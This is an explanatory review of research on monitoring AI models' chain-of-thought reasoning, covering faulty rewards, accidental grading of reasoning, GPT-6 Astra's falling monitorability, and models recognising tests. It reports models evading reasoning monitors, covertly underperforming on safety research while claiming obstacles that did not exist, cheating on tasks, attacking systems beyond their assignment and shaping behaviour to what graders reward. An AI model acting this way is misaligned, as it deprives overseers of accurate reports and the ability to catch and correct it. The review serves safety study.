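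Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the faulty reward visible. They had another language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring attempts and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training with this description in half the prompts, and taught the model to produce the same reasoning without it. The monitor flagged 85% of the bad cases, up from 18%. The models still did what the faulty reward favoured 79% of the time, so the method mostly exposed the problem without fixing it. On the response-scoring task, the monitor also flagged more of the models trained on the correct reward.

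### Tasks that require written reasoning

A step should be harder to leave out of a model's reasoning if the model cannot do the task without writing that step down. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model needs it to reach its answer. Drori and colleagues consider their results compatible with this, because the steps that disappeared were ones the model did not need to write.

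Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that the argument needs a qualification. They selected difficult medical cases that a model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning, then removed one fact about the patient at a time. If a model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, that fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% of the correct diagnoses.

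By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never mentioned these influences in its reasoning. This may be because the model needs written steps for one part of the problem, such as converting laboratory values, but can take the patient's sex into account without writing anything. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning will reveal a factor if the model needs many consecutive steps to handle that specific factor.

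### Rewards that conflict with honest reasoning

Developers sometimes want to reward or penalise the reasoning text, for instance to keep it short. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, a March 2026 paper by Max Kaufmann and colleagues, offers a way to predict when this will make the reasoning less informative, by comparing the text that the reasoning reward favours with the steps the model needs to get a good answer.

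Suppose a coin starts heads up, and the model must say which side is up after someone turns it over, leaves it, then turns it over twice more. The answer is tails. If the model cannot do this without written steps, it needs to keep track of the coin in those steps.

| Reward on the reasoning | Category | Reasoning that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| For giving the correct side after each step | Aligned | "Turned: tails. Left: tails. Turned: heads. Turned: tails." |
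| For writing in capitals | Orthogonal | "TURNED: TAILS. LEFT: TAILS. TURNED: HEADS. TURNED: TAILS." |
| For being extremely short | In conflict | "t t h t" |

An aligned reward encourages steps that help the model reach the right answer. An orthogonal reward changes the style but still lets the model describe those steps. A reward is in conflict if text describing the necessary steps cannot score well. In the last row, the model may still be tracking the coin correctly, but a reader who did not know the task could not tell that the letters referred to a coin.

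Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on a coin-tracking task and one where a model inserts hidden flaws into code. On both tasks, rewards they had classified as in conflict made the reasoning much less monitorable, while aligned and orthogonal rewards did not. Models also found it harder to score well on the conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier attempts to train against a monitor did not make the reasoning less monitorable.

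Under the framework, training can conflict with accurate reasoning even if developers place no reward on the reasoning, because the effects of rewards on answers can spill over into it. For example, a penalty on answers that mention a hint acts like a small, unintended penalty on reasoning that mentions it. If the model still needs the hint to answer correctly, that penalty conflicts with an accurate description of what the model is doing. Developers who use the framework would therefore need to consider the indirect effects of their output rewards as well as any rewards they place on the reasoning.

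### The cost of brevity

A developer may reward short reasoning because it makes a model cheaper to run. The developer is then grading the reasoning, but only for its length, and may not expect this to make the content less informative.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. They penalised long responses only when all the attempts at a question were correct. Attempts at or below the median length for that question received no penalty. Above the median, the penalty rose steadily with length, reaching one point for the longest attempt. If the median were 400 tokens and the longest attempt had 800, an attempt with 600 would lose half a point.

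Anwar and colleagues measured the effect with a method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Another language model rates the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and for coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Anwar and colleagues multiplied the two ratings and took the square root, so reasoning rated 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage would score about 3.46.

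| Test | Score before brevity training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores were still fairly high after 200 steps, but the model's accuracy had also fallen, from 50% to 44% on GPQA-Diamond and from 78% to 59% on AIME. The lower scores are a sign that steps were missing from the reasoning, but they do not show that the model was concealing anything. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that their method does not test whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

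### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer predictable

Anwar and colleagues then tried to recover the lost monitorability without training on a monitor's verdicts. Their objective uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning adds to what a reader can learn about the answer from the prompt.

Suppose a model given a certain prompt chooses A half the time and B half the time. If its reasoning always shows which one it will choose, the reasoning provides one bit of information about the choice. If the reasoning lets a reader guess correctly 75% of the time, it provides about 0.19 bits. If the model always chooses A, even very clear reasoning provides none, because a reader who knows the model could predict the answer from the prompt alone.

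Anwar and colleagues estimate this during training by sampling several attempts at the same prompt. For each attempt, they compare the probability of its answer given its own reasoning with the average probability of that answer given the reasoning from each of the attempts. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the reasoning makes the answer 1.8 times as likely, and the attempt earns a reward based on the logarithm of that ratio. Reasoning that would fit any of the answers equally well earns no reward.

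The method focuses on the less informative attempts. It also limits how much training can change the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to give familiar words a private meaning.

Starting from the model after 200 steps of brevity training, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, which would bring the score back to about 3.66. The model kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On the other two tests, the method recovered less: 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME.

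It also helped with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. The share of its programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of cheats that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

### Does this make monitorability a target?

Conditional mutual information becomes a target here because the model is rewarded for raising it, but monitorability does not, since the training never uses a monitor's verdict. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can help a monitor only if it gives information about the output, but that giving such information does not guarantee that it helps. For example, reasoning might reveal which method a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats. Training could then raise the mutual information by adding detail about the method, without making a monitor any better at catching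 cheating.

In some environments, the correlation between mutual information and the monitor's accuracy weakened. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model against a monitor on programming tasks, the two measures fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84. When they added mutual information to the reward, the correlation dropped to 0.19, but the monitor's accuracy stayed high. Two measures that both stay high vary little, so their correlation can be low even if they are still related. The drop is consistent with Goodhart's law, but it does not by itself show that mutual information had stopped working as a target.

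Anwar and colleagues got a more worrying result when they told the model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of attempts whose reasoning stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The mutual information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, while the coverage rating fell from 3.81 to 3.52. They do not consider the rise in the estimate meaningful, and they found explicit attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases. But the repetition suggests that a model told about the target may adjust its reasoning to meet it in ways that do not help a monitor.

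The approach also breaks Mowshowitz's rule against training on the reasoning, which some developers have broken by accident. Developers who use it would still need held-out monitors to judge the result, and they should count false alarms as well as catches. When Anwar and colleagues removed the limit on how far answers could change in the programming experiment, the monitor caught more of the remaining cheats (54.5%) but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programs without cheats, up from 3.9% with the limit.

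## Reasoning traces in released models

Most experiments in which ungraded reasoning became less informative used small models, and researchers often designed the rewards to cause the problem. Released models are a more realistic test. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models, and since 2025 it has published measurements of how much a monitor can learn from that reasoning. The results looked fairly reassuring until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a substantial fall in how much a monitor could learn.

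### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each one, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. OpenAI then checks the monitor's answer.

| Kind of evaluation | Example | Question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | OpenAI adds a hint to a question | Did the hint influence the answer? |
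| Process | Only certain theorems can solve a mathematics problem | Which steps did the model take? |
| Outcome-property | The model can cheat on a programming task | Did it cheat? |

The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) times its specificity (the share of other cases it doesn't flag). If a monitor flags 90% of cheating programs and doesn't flag 80% of honest ones, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every program would score 0 because its specificity would be 0.

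Intervention evaluations are harder to score because a model that sees a hint might have given the same answer without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a related score that allows for this. The score is based on the smallest share of the answers that must be due to the hint, which Bürger and colleagues also calculate. If that share is 75% and the monitor attributes 45% of the answers to the hint, the score is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6.

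Researchers leave out questions on which the hint has no effect. But if they choose the questions using the same responses they score, they will favour questions where luck exaggerated the effect, just as developers who pick the best of 100 classifiers favour a lucky one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's evaluations to another developer's model, avoids this by using one set of responses to choose the questions and scoring another.

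In 2025, OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reading the reasoning nearly always worked much better than reading only the model's actions and answers. During two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI warned that these two runs did not rule out a decline with much more training. It also expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller models of the same ability, because larger models can do more of their processing internally before writing each token.

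### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models. During parts of their training, the language models that scored their work could also read their chains of thought. OpenAI discovered this when it scanned earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such errors.

*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account. Redwood had seen an early draft. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

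OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' rewards, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the features of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

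Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that an average score could miss the loss of rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected samples, a model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader penalized the statement. That would be about 15 in every million samples across the whole training run. (Redwood's figure is ten times as large, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to leave out such statements while its other reasoning stayed the same.

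This would hardly change a monitorability score. Suppose the evaluations contain 10,000 cases that the monitor should flag, and it catches 9,000 of them, including ten that it catches only because of a rare statement of this kind. If those statements disappeared, the monitor's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89.9%. The score might not change at all, because most evaluations test for something else, such as whether the model used a hint.

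Redwood estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about releasing these models. It tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the error had suppressed signs of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. If it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out, but developers might lose an early warning that the model had dangerous goals.

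This assessment depends on trusting OpenAI, which added important details to its post at Redwood's request but kept others private. Redwood wrote that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting the evidence.

### How much grading is too much

Anthropic made a similar mistake in a larger share of its training. Redwood Research notes that graders could see the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, the error affected only graphical interface tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems.

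The 8% figure does not show that Anthropic's models came under more pressure than OpenAI's. If a program checks only whether a model has filled in a spreadsheet correctly, the reasoning cannot affect the reward even if the program has access to it. If another language model reads the whole transcript, though, it might penalise an admission of cheating. The pressure depends on three quantities:

pressure on the reasoning = share of samples exposed × how much the reasoning affects their rewards × size of the training run.

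Redwood tried to put an upper limit on how much of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training was affected. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too imprecise to rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grades. Since 1.5% of samples were exposed, that would be 0.015% of the run. OpenAI treats the size of the run as commercially sensitive, but Redwood guessed that it might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the affected part would be 1.5 billion tokens. This could be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

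OpenAI's experiments are therefore better evidence than the small percentage. Redwood found them compelling for the features OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But training may change some features faster than others, so the experiments do not show how much grading is safe for rare statements about a model's goals.

Simple checks could prevent much of the problem. A developer who inspected 100 random samples would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one exposed sample if 1.5% were exposed, and would almost certainly see one if 8% were. But the developer would have to know what to look for, and would usually miss an error that affected one sample in 10,000.

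### Astra in ordinary tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using much the same evaluations as in 2025. In the ordinary tests, OpenAI did not encourage the models to hide anything from the monitor.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
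| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the fall to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Sometimes Astra wrote almost no reasoning.

Comparing the two models at the same reasoning length helps identify the cause, but it understates the loss in practice. Suppose that short reasoning scores 0.4 and long reasoning scores 0.8 for both models. If the older model writes short reasoning 20% of the time and the newer one 60% of the time, their average scores are 0.72 and 0.56. A monitor has to work with whatever reasoning the model writes, so the difference in average scores matters more to a developer who relies on monitoring.

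Asking the model to explain itself afterwards might recover some of this. In 2025, OpenAI found that monitorability improved when the model was asked a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and the monitor read the reasoning before its reply. The improvement was largest for models that had reasoned only briefly.

Reasoning length does not fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. On two evaluations, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions, OpenAI found that the difference remained even when Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's. Astra's answers shifted when the circumstances changed, but the grounds given in its reasoning appeared independent of those circumstances.

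Astra's higher score for actions and answers is only partly good news. On two evaluations, its final answers acknowledged the hint more often than Sol's did. But on another, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra was worse at concealing a forbidden action, and OpenAI did not take this as a sign that Astra was trying less hard to conceal it.

OpenAI later found a related problem in its own research. According to Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when they presented the task as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research to make models more capable. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious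 decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it for misalignment.

Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. If he is right, there may have been no decision for the reasoning to conceal. Even so, the reasoning gave a monitor little warning of what Astra would do.

### Control over the reasoning

A model may also be able to make its reasoning less useful by deliberately changing it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability, called controllability, by instructing models to reason in particular ways, such as only in lower-case letters. It tested 13 models, and none from the latest generation followed the instructions more than 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a figure of 36.1%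 for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Controllability fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell with more reinforcement learning, by a factor of more than ten in one small model. OpenAI concluded that controllability was then unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring and promised to report it for future models.

Astra did much better on these tests. OpenAI compared three models when their reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

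| Model | Share of instructions about the reasoning that it followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar change in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. Sol's score was already more than nine times that of GPT-5.5 Thinking, so the increase began before Astra. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had reported in March.

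A model that can write in lower case can't necessarily hide a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability across 12 models depended on both the instruction and the evaluation. Tests in which a model has something to hide are therefore more informative.

### Tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to avoid detection

In one such test, OpenAI told models to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. Astra was also better than Sol at getting past such monitors in sabotage tests, but a specialised monitor that also read Astra's actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes did not give an incident the highest priority.

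OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks it could only do by writing that reasoning out. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard math problems during other work, a monitor that read everything always detected this.

In another test, which resembles the studies of observed doctors and nurses, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system. When the instructions did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra still carried out attacks, so telling it about the monitor made its reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. A monitor that also read Astra's actions caught every attack. In the test with deliberate mistakes, by contrast, mentioning the monitor made little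 difference unless OpenAI also told Astra to avoid it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors does come largely from those tests, but the monitorability score also fell in the ordinary tests.

In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's statement that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

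### Competing explanations

The best-supported explanation is that Astra has less need to reason in text. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning. AISI estimated that, under the same restriction, Astra could solve mathematics competition problems that take a person 30.9 minutes about half the time, while Sol could do so only for problems that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

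OpenAI also found that controllability had risen along with the ability to work without written reasoning. This does not show that one caused the other, since a third change could have increased both.

One possible cause is Astra's architecture, the structure of the network that processes the text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed the architecture to allow more processing before each token of reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the number of successive steps in this processing is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the rise in controllability. But that statement does not cover the fall in monitorability, which the extra processing could have caused by making written reasoning less necessary.

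OpenAI may since have given architecture a larger role. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of training from GPT-5 to Astra attributes the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing, as well as to greater capability. This is a press account, and it does not give the contribution of each factor.

Rewards on answers may also have affected Astra's reasoning indirectly. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant degree, but this does not rule out indirect pressure. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary between text they grade and text they leave alone. The experiments by Drori and colleagues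 show how such pressure can reach the reasoning, but nobody has published a measurement of it in Astra.

Astra could also have inherited less informative reasoning from earlier models. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and thinks that this or spillover could easily matter more than the accidental grading. If an older model had learned to leave something out of its reasoning, a newer model trained on its outputs could learn to do the same, even if no grader saw the newer model's reasoning. There is no public evidence that this happened with Astra.

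Outsiders have little chance to check any of these explanations. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, according to Understanding AI, had raised concerns about keeping models legible. One was Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the March study of controllability. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings were not about raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account.

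### Evidence that could identify the cause

If OpenAI is right that it did not grade Astra's reasoning directly to any significant extent, keeping a measure out of the reward is not enough to preserve it. OpenAI could learn why by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Less need to reason in text | Test Astra on tasks that it cannot do without writing | Monitorability returns to Sol's level |
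| Architecture | Train two models that differ only in architecture | Only the model with the new architecture becomes harder to monitor |
| Spillover | Repeat the training without penalties on outputs | The reasoning stays informative |
| Inherited data | Remove older models' outputs from the training data | The reasoning stays informative |
| Pressure to be brief | Repeat the training without any reward for short reasoning | The reasoning becomes longer and more informative |

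Knowing when monitorability changed would also help identify the cause. If it were already low before reinforcement learning began, inherited data or the architecture would be more likely causes than spillover during that stage. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which suggests that something in that stage contributed to the rise, but monitorability might have changed at a different time.

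These experiments would be expensive at Astra's scale, and smaller models may not give the same results. In the March study, reinforcement learning made a small model's reasoning less controllable, but it made Astra's more controllable.

The causes could also work together. A new architecture might make some written steps unnecessary, and a penalty on outputs might then remove them, as it did in Drori and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the monitorability score is 0.80 with neither change, 0.78 with only the new architecture, 0.75 with only the penalty, and 0.55 with both. Removing only the architecture would recover 0.20 of the lost 0.25, and removing only the penalty would recover 0.23. Either change would seem to be nearly the whole cause if tested alone, so OpenAI would need to test them separately and together.

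## Language models that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may behave differently in a safety test than in ordinary use, even if the test isn't used for training. It can detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as simulated tools that give inconsistent replies or an obstacle that looks designed to provoke a particular response. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness", whether or not it affects the model's behaviour.

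Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real situations. They also misbehave in 10% of the tests they mistake for real situations, but in only 2% of the tests they recognise as tests.

| | Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Newer model | 60% | 5.2% | 10% |

The newer model appears to misbehave almost 40% less often, although it is no safer. The comparison would still be fair if both models recognised the same share of tests, because both scores would be too low by the same amount. But recognition tends to increase with each generation, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the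 next.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it may behave the same even when it does mention it. Researchers measure recognition, mentions and changes in behaviour in different ways.

| What the model does | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | Ask the model, or look for signs in its internal activity | The signs are hard to interpret |
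| Says so | Have another model search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested | Misses silent recognition |
| Acts differently because of it | Change what the model believes about the situation, keep the task the same, and compare | The change may affect more than the belief |

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used several measures of whether a model recognises a test on 37 openly available models. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant, so a model that scores high on one measure may well score low on another.

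A low rate of mentioning tests is hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic's further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and predicts that later models will mention tests less as they get better at spotting them, partly because they won't need to deliberate about something obvious.

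### How common it has become

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an early measurement of the trend, published in September 2025. They compared early and late versions of a model from one experimental reinforcement learning run. Spoken awareness of being tested rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one, according to a talk by Apollo's director, Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Training meant to improve the behaviour of another model, o3, also at least doubled its awareness.

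The 2026 figures come from different tests, so readers should compare them only within a row.

| Test | Newest model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, spoken awareness | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1%, or 50.6% when it reasoned for longest | GPT-5.5: 27.7% (compare with 41.1%) |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work, spoken awareness | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Anthropic's automated audits, internal signs of awareness linked to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

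Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested. Apollo also had only three days for its tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported still more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, in a system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

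Anthropic's figure measures something narrower than recognition. Investigators examine the model's internal activity during each audit, and another model scores their findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and that this appeared to affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card contains almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot use the 43% to correct the other results.

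### Estimating the effect on behaviour

The simplest method is to compare tests that the model recognised with tests that it did not. OpenAI made a similar comparison in its simulated coding work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Openly recognising a test therefore does not explain why Astra received fewer flags, but recognising one without saying so still might.

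This method can also show an effect that does not exist, because the tests that look most artificial may also be the ones that most tempt a model to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of crude tests and 10% of subtle ones, whether or not it recognises them. It recognises 80 of 100 crude tests and 20 of 100 subtle ones. It will then misbehave in 26% of the tests it recognises and 14% of the others, so recognition will appear to almost double its misbehaviour.

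Researchers can avoid this by changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested, without changing the task. Apollo and OpenAI did so in 2025 by altering the model's reasoning. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting such remarks had only a limited effect on open models.

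Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, reports that when Anthropic did this for a system card in April 2026, the model cooperated more with human misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that awareness of being tested had been reducing some kinds of misbehaviour. However, the same internal activity might also help the model notice that a request is harmful, in which case suppressing it would make the model less careful for reasons unrelated to tests.

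An easier experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered a chance to cheat and added one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for the main comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

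### When the test makes a model look worse

Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse in tests than in use. OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test puts a model in a simulated workplace where something blocks its task, such as a denied request for access. The model passes if it does not try to get around the block. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' test results with their decisions in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

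The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of the tests, but their pass rate seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it. They passed 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that mistakes a warning for one of these instructions may well treat ignoring it as the right answer.

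In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score. Naming the correct objective raised the score substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This may help explain peralice's result, because a line about measuring agents' behaviour also gives a clue to what the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should report what kind of test models think they are in, not just how often they recognise one.

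The finding complicates one result in Astra's system card, where Sol tried to get around the block in 64% of Respecting Warnings runs and Astra in only 19%. Some of that improvement could come from Astra guessing the test's purpose better. But the comparison with real use is uncertain. Infobae notes that the researchers could match tests to real situations only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

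A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. Astra attacked open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The runs would be much weaker evidence of danger if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going outside their assignments.

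### How old rewards affect a test that has none

A safety test may offer no reward, but the model has already been through a long period of training in which graders rewarded its answers. It could have learned to do what the user asks, or to work out what the grader wants and do that. Both earn the same reward when the grader wants what the user asked for, so training does not clearly favour the first. The learned habit remains after the rewards stop, and a test that resembles training can bring it out. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the stakes are zero in such a test, but they were not zero when the model learned its behaviour.

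In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a random odd number, while an apparently stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. They call this reward-seeking, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

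A model can seek reward without writing about it, so researchers measured how its behaviour changed with its beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, to give them opposite beliefs about what graders and users preferred. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded "list comprehensions", a compact way to write a loop in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of writing comprehensions minus the second copy's.

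Made-up figures for three kinds of model show how this works.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users do not | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader does not | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Follows the user | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Writes comprehensions whatever anyone wants | 80% | 80% | 0 |

With only the first copy, the researchers could not tell the model in the top row from the one in the bottom row.

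They applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap stayed fairly flat and near zero. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

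The late version's honesty also depended on what it believed about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended largely on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less. A model could therefore score high on an honesty test because it is honest, or only because it thinks the grader is checking for honesty.

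Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose dispositions they partly knew. Training an open model to exploit faulty graders raised its gap from 33 to 86 points. Three other models, each trained to please either users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, sided with that party on short Python tasks. But these checks used coding style rather than honesty, and nobody knows the true disposition of a model like o3. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how strongly the released model sought reward. The method also does not show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

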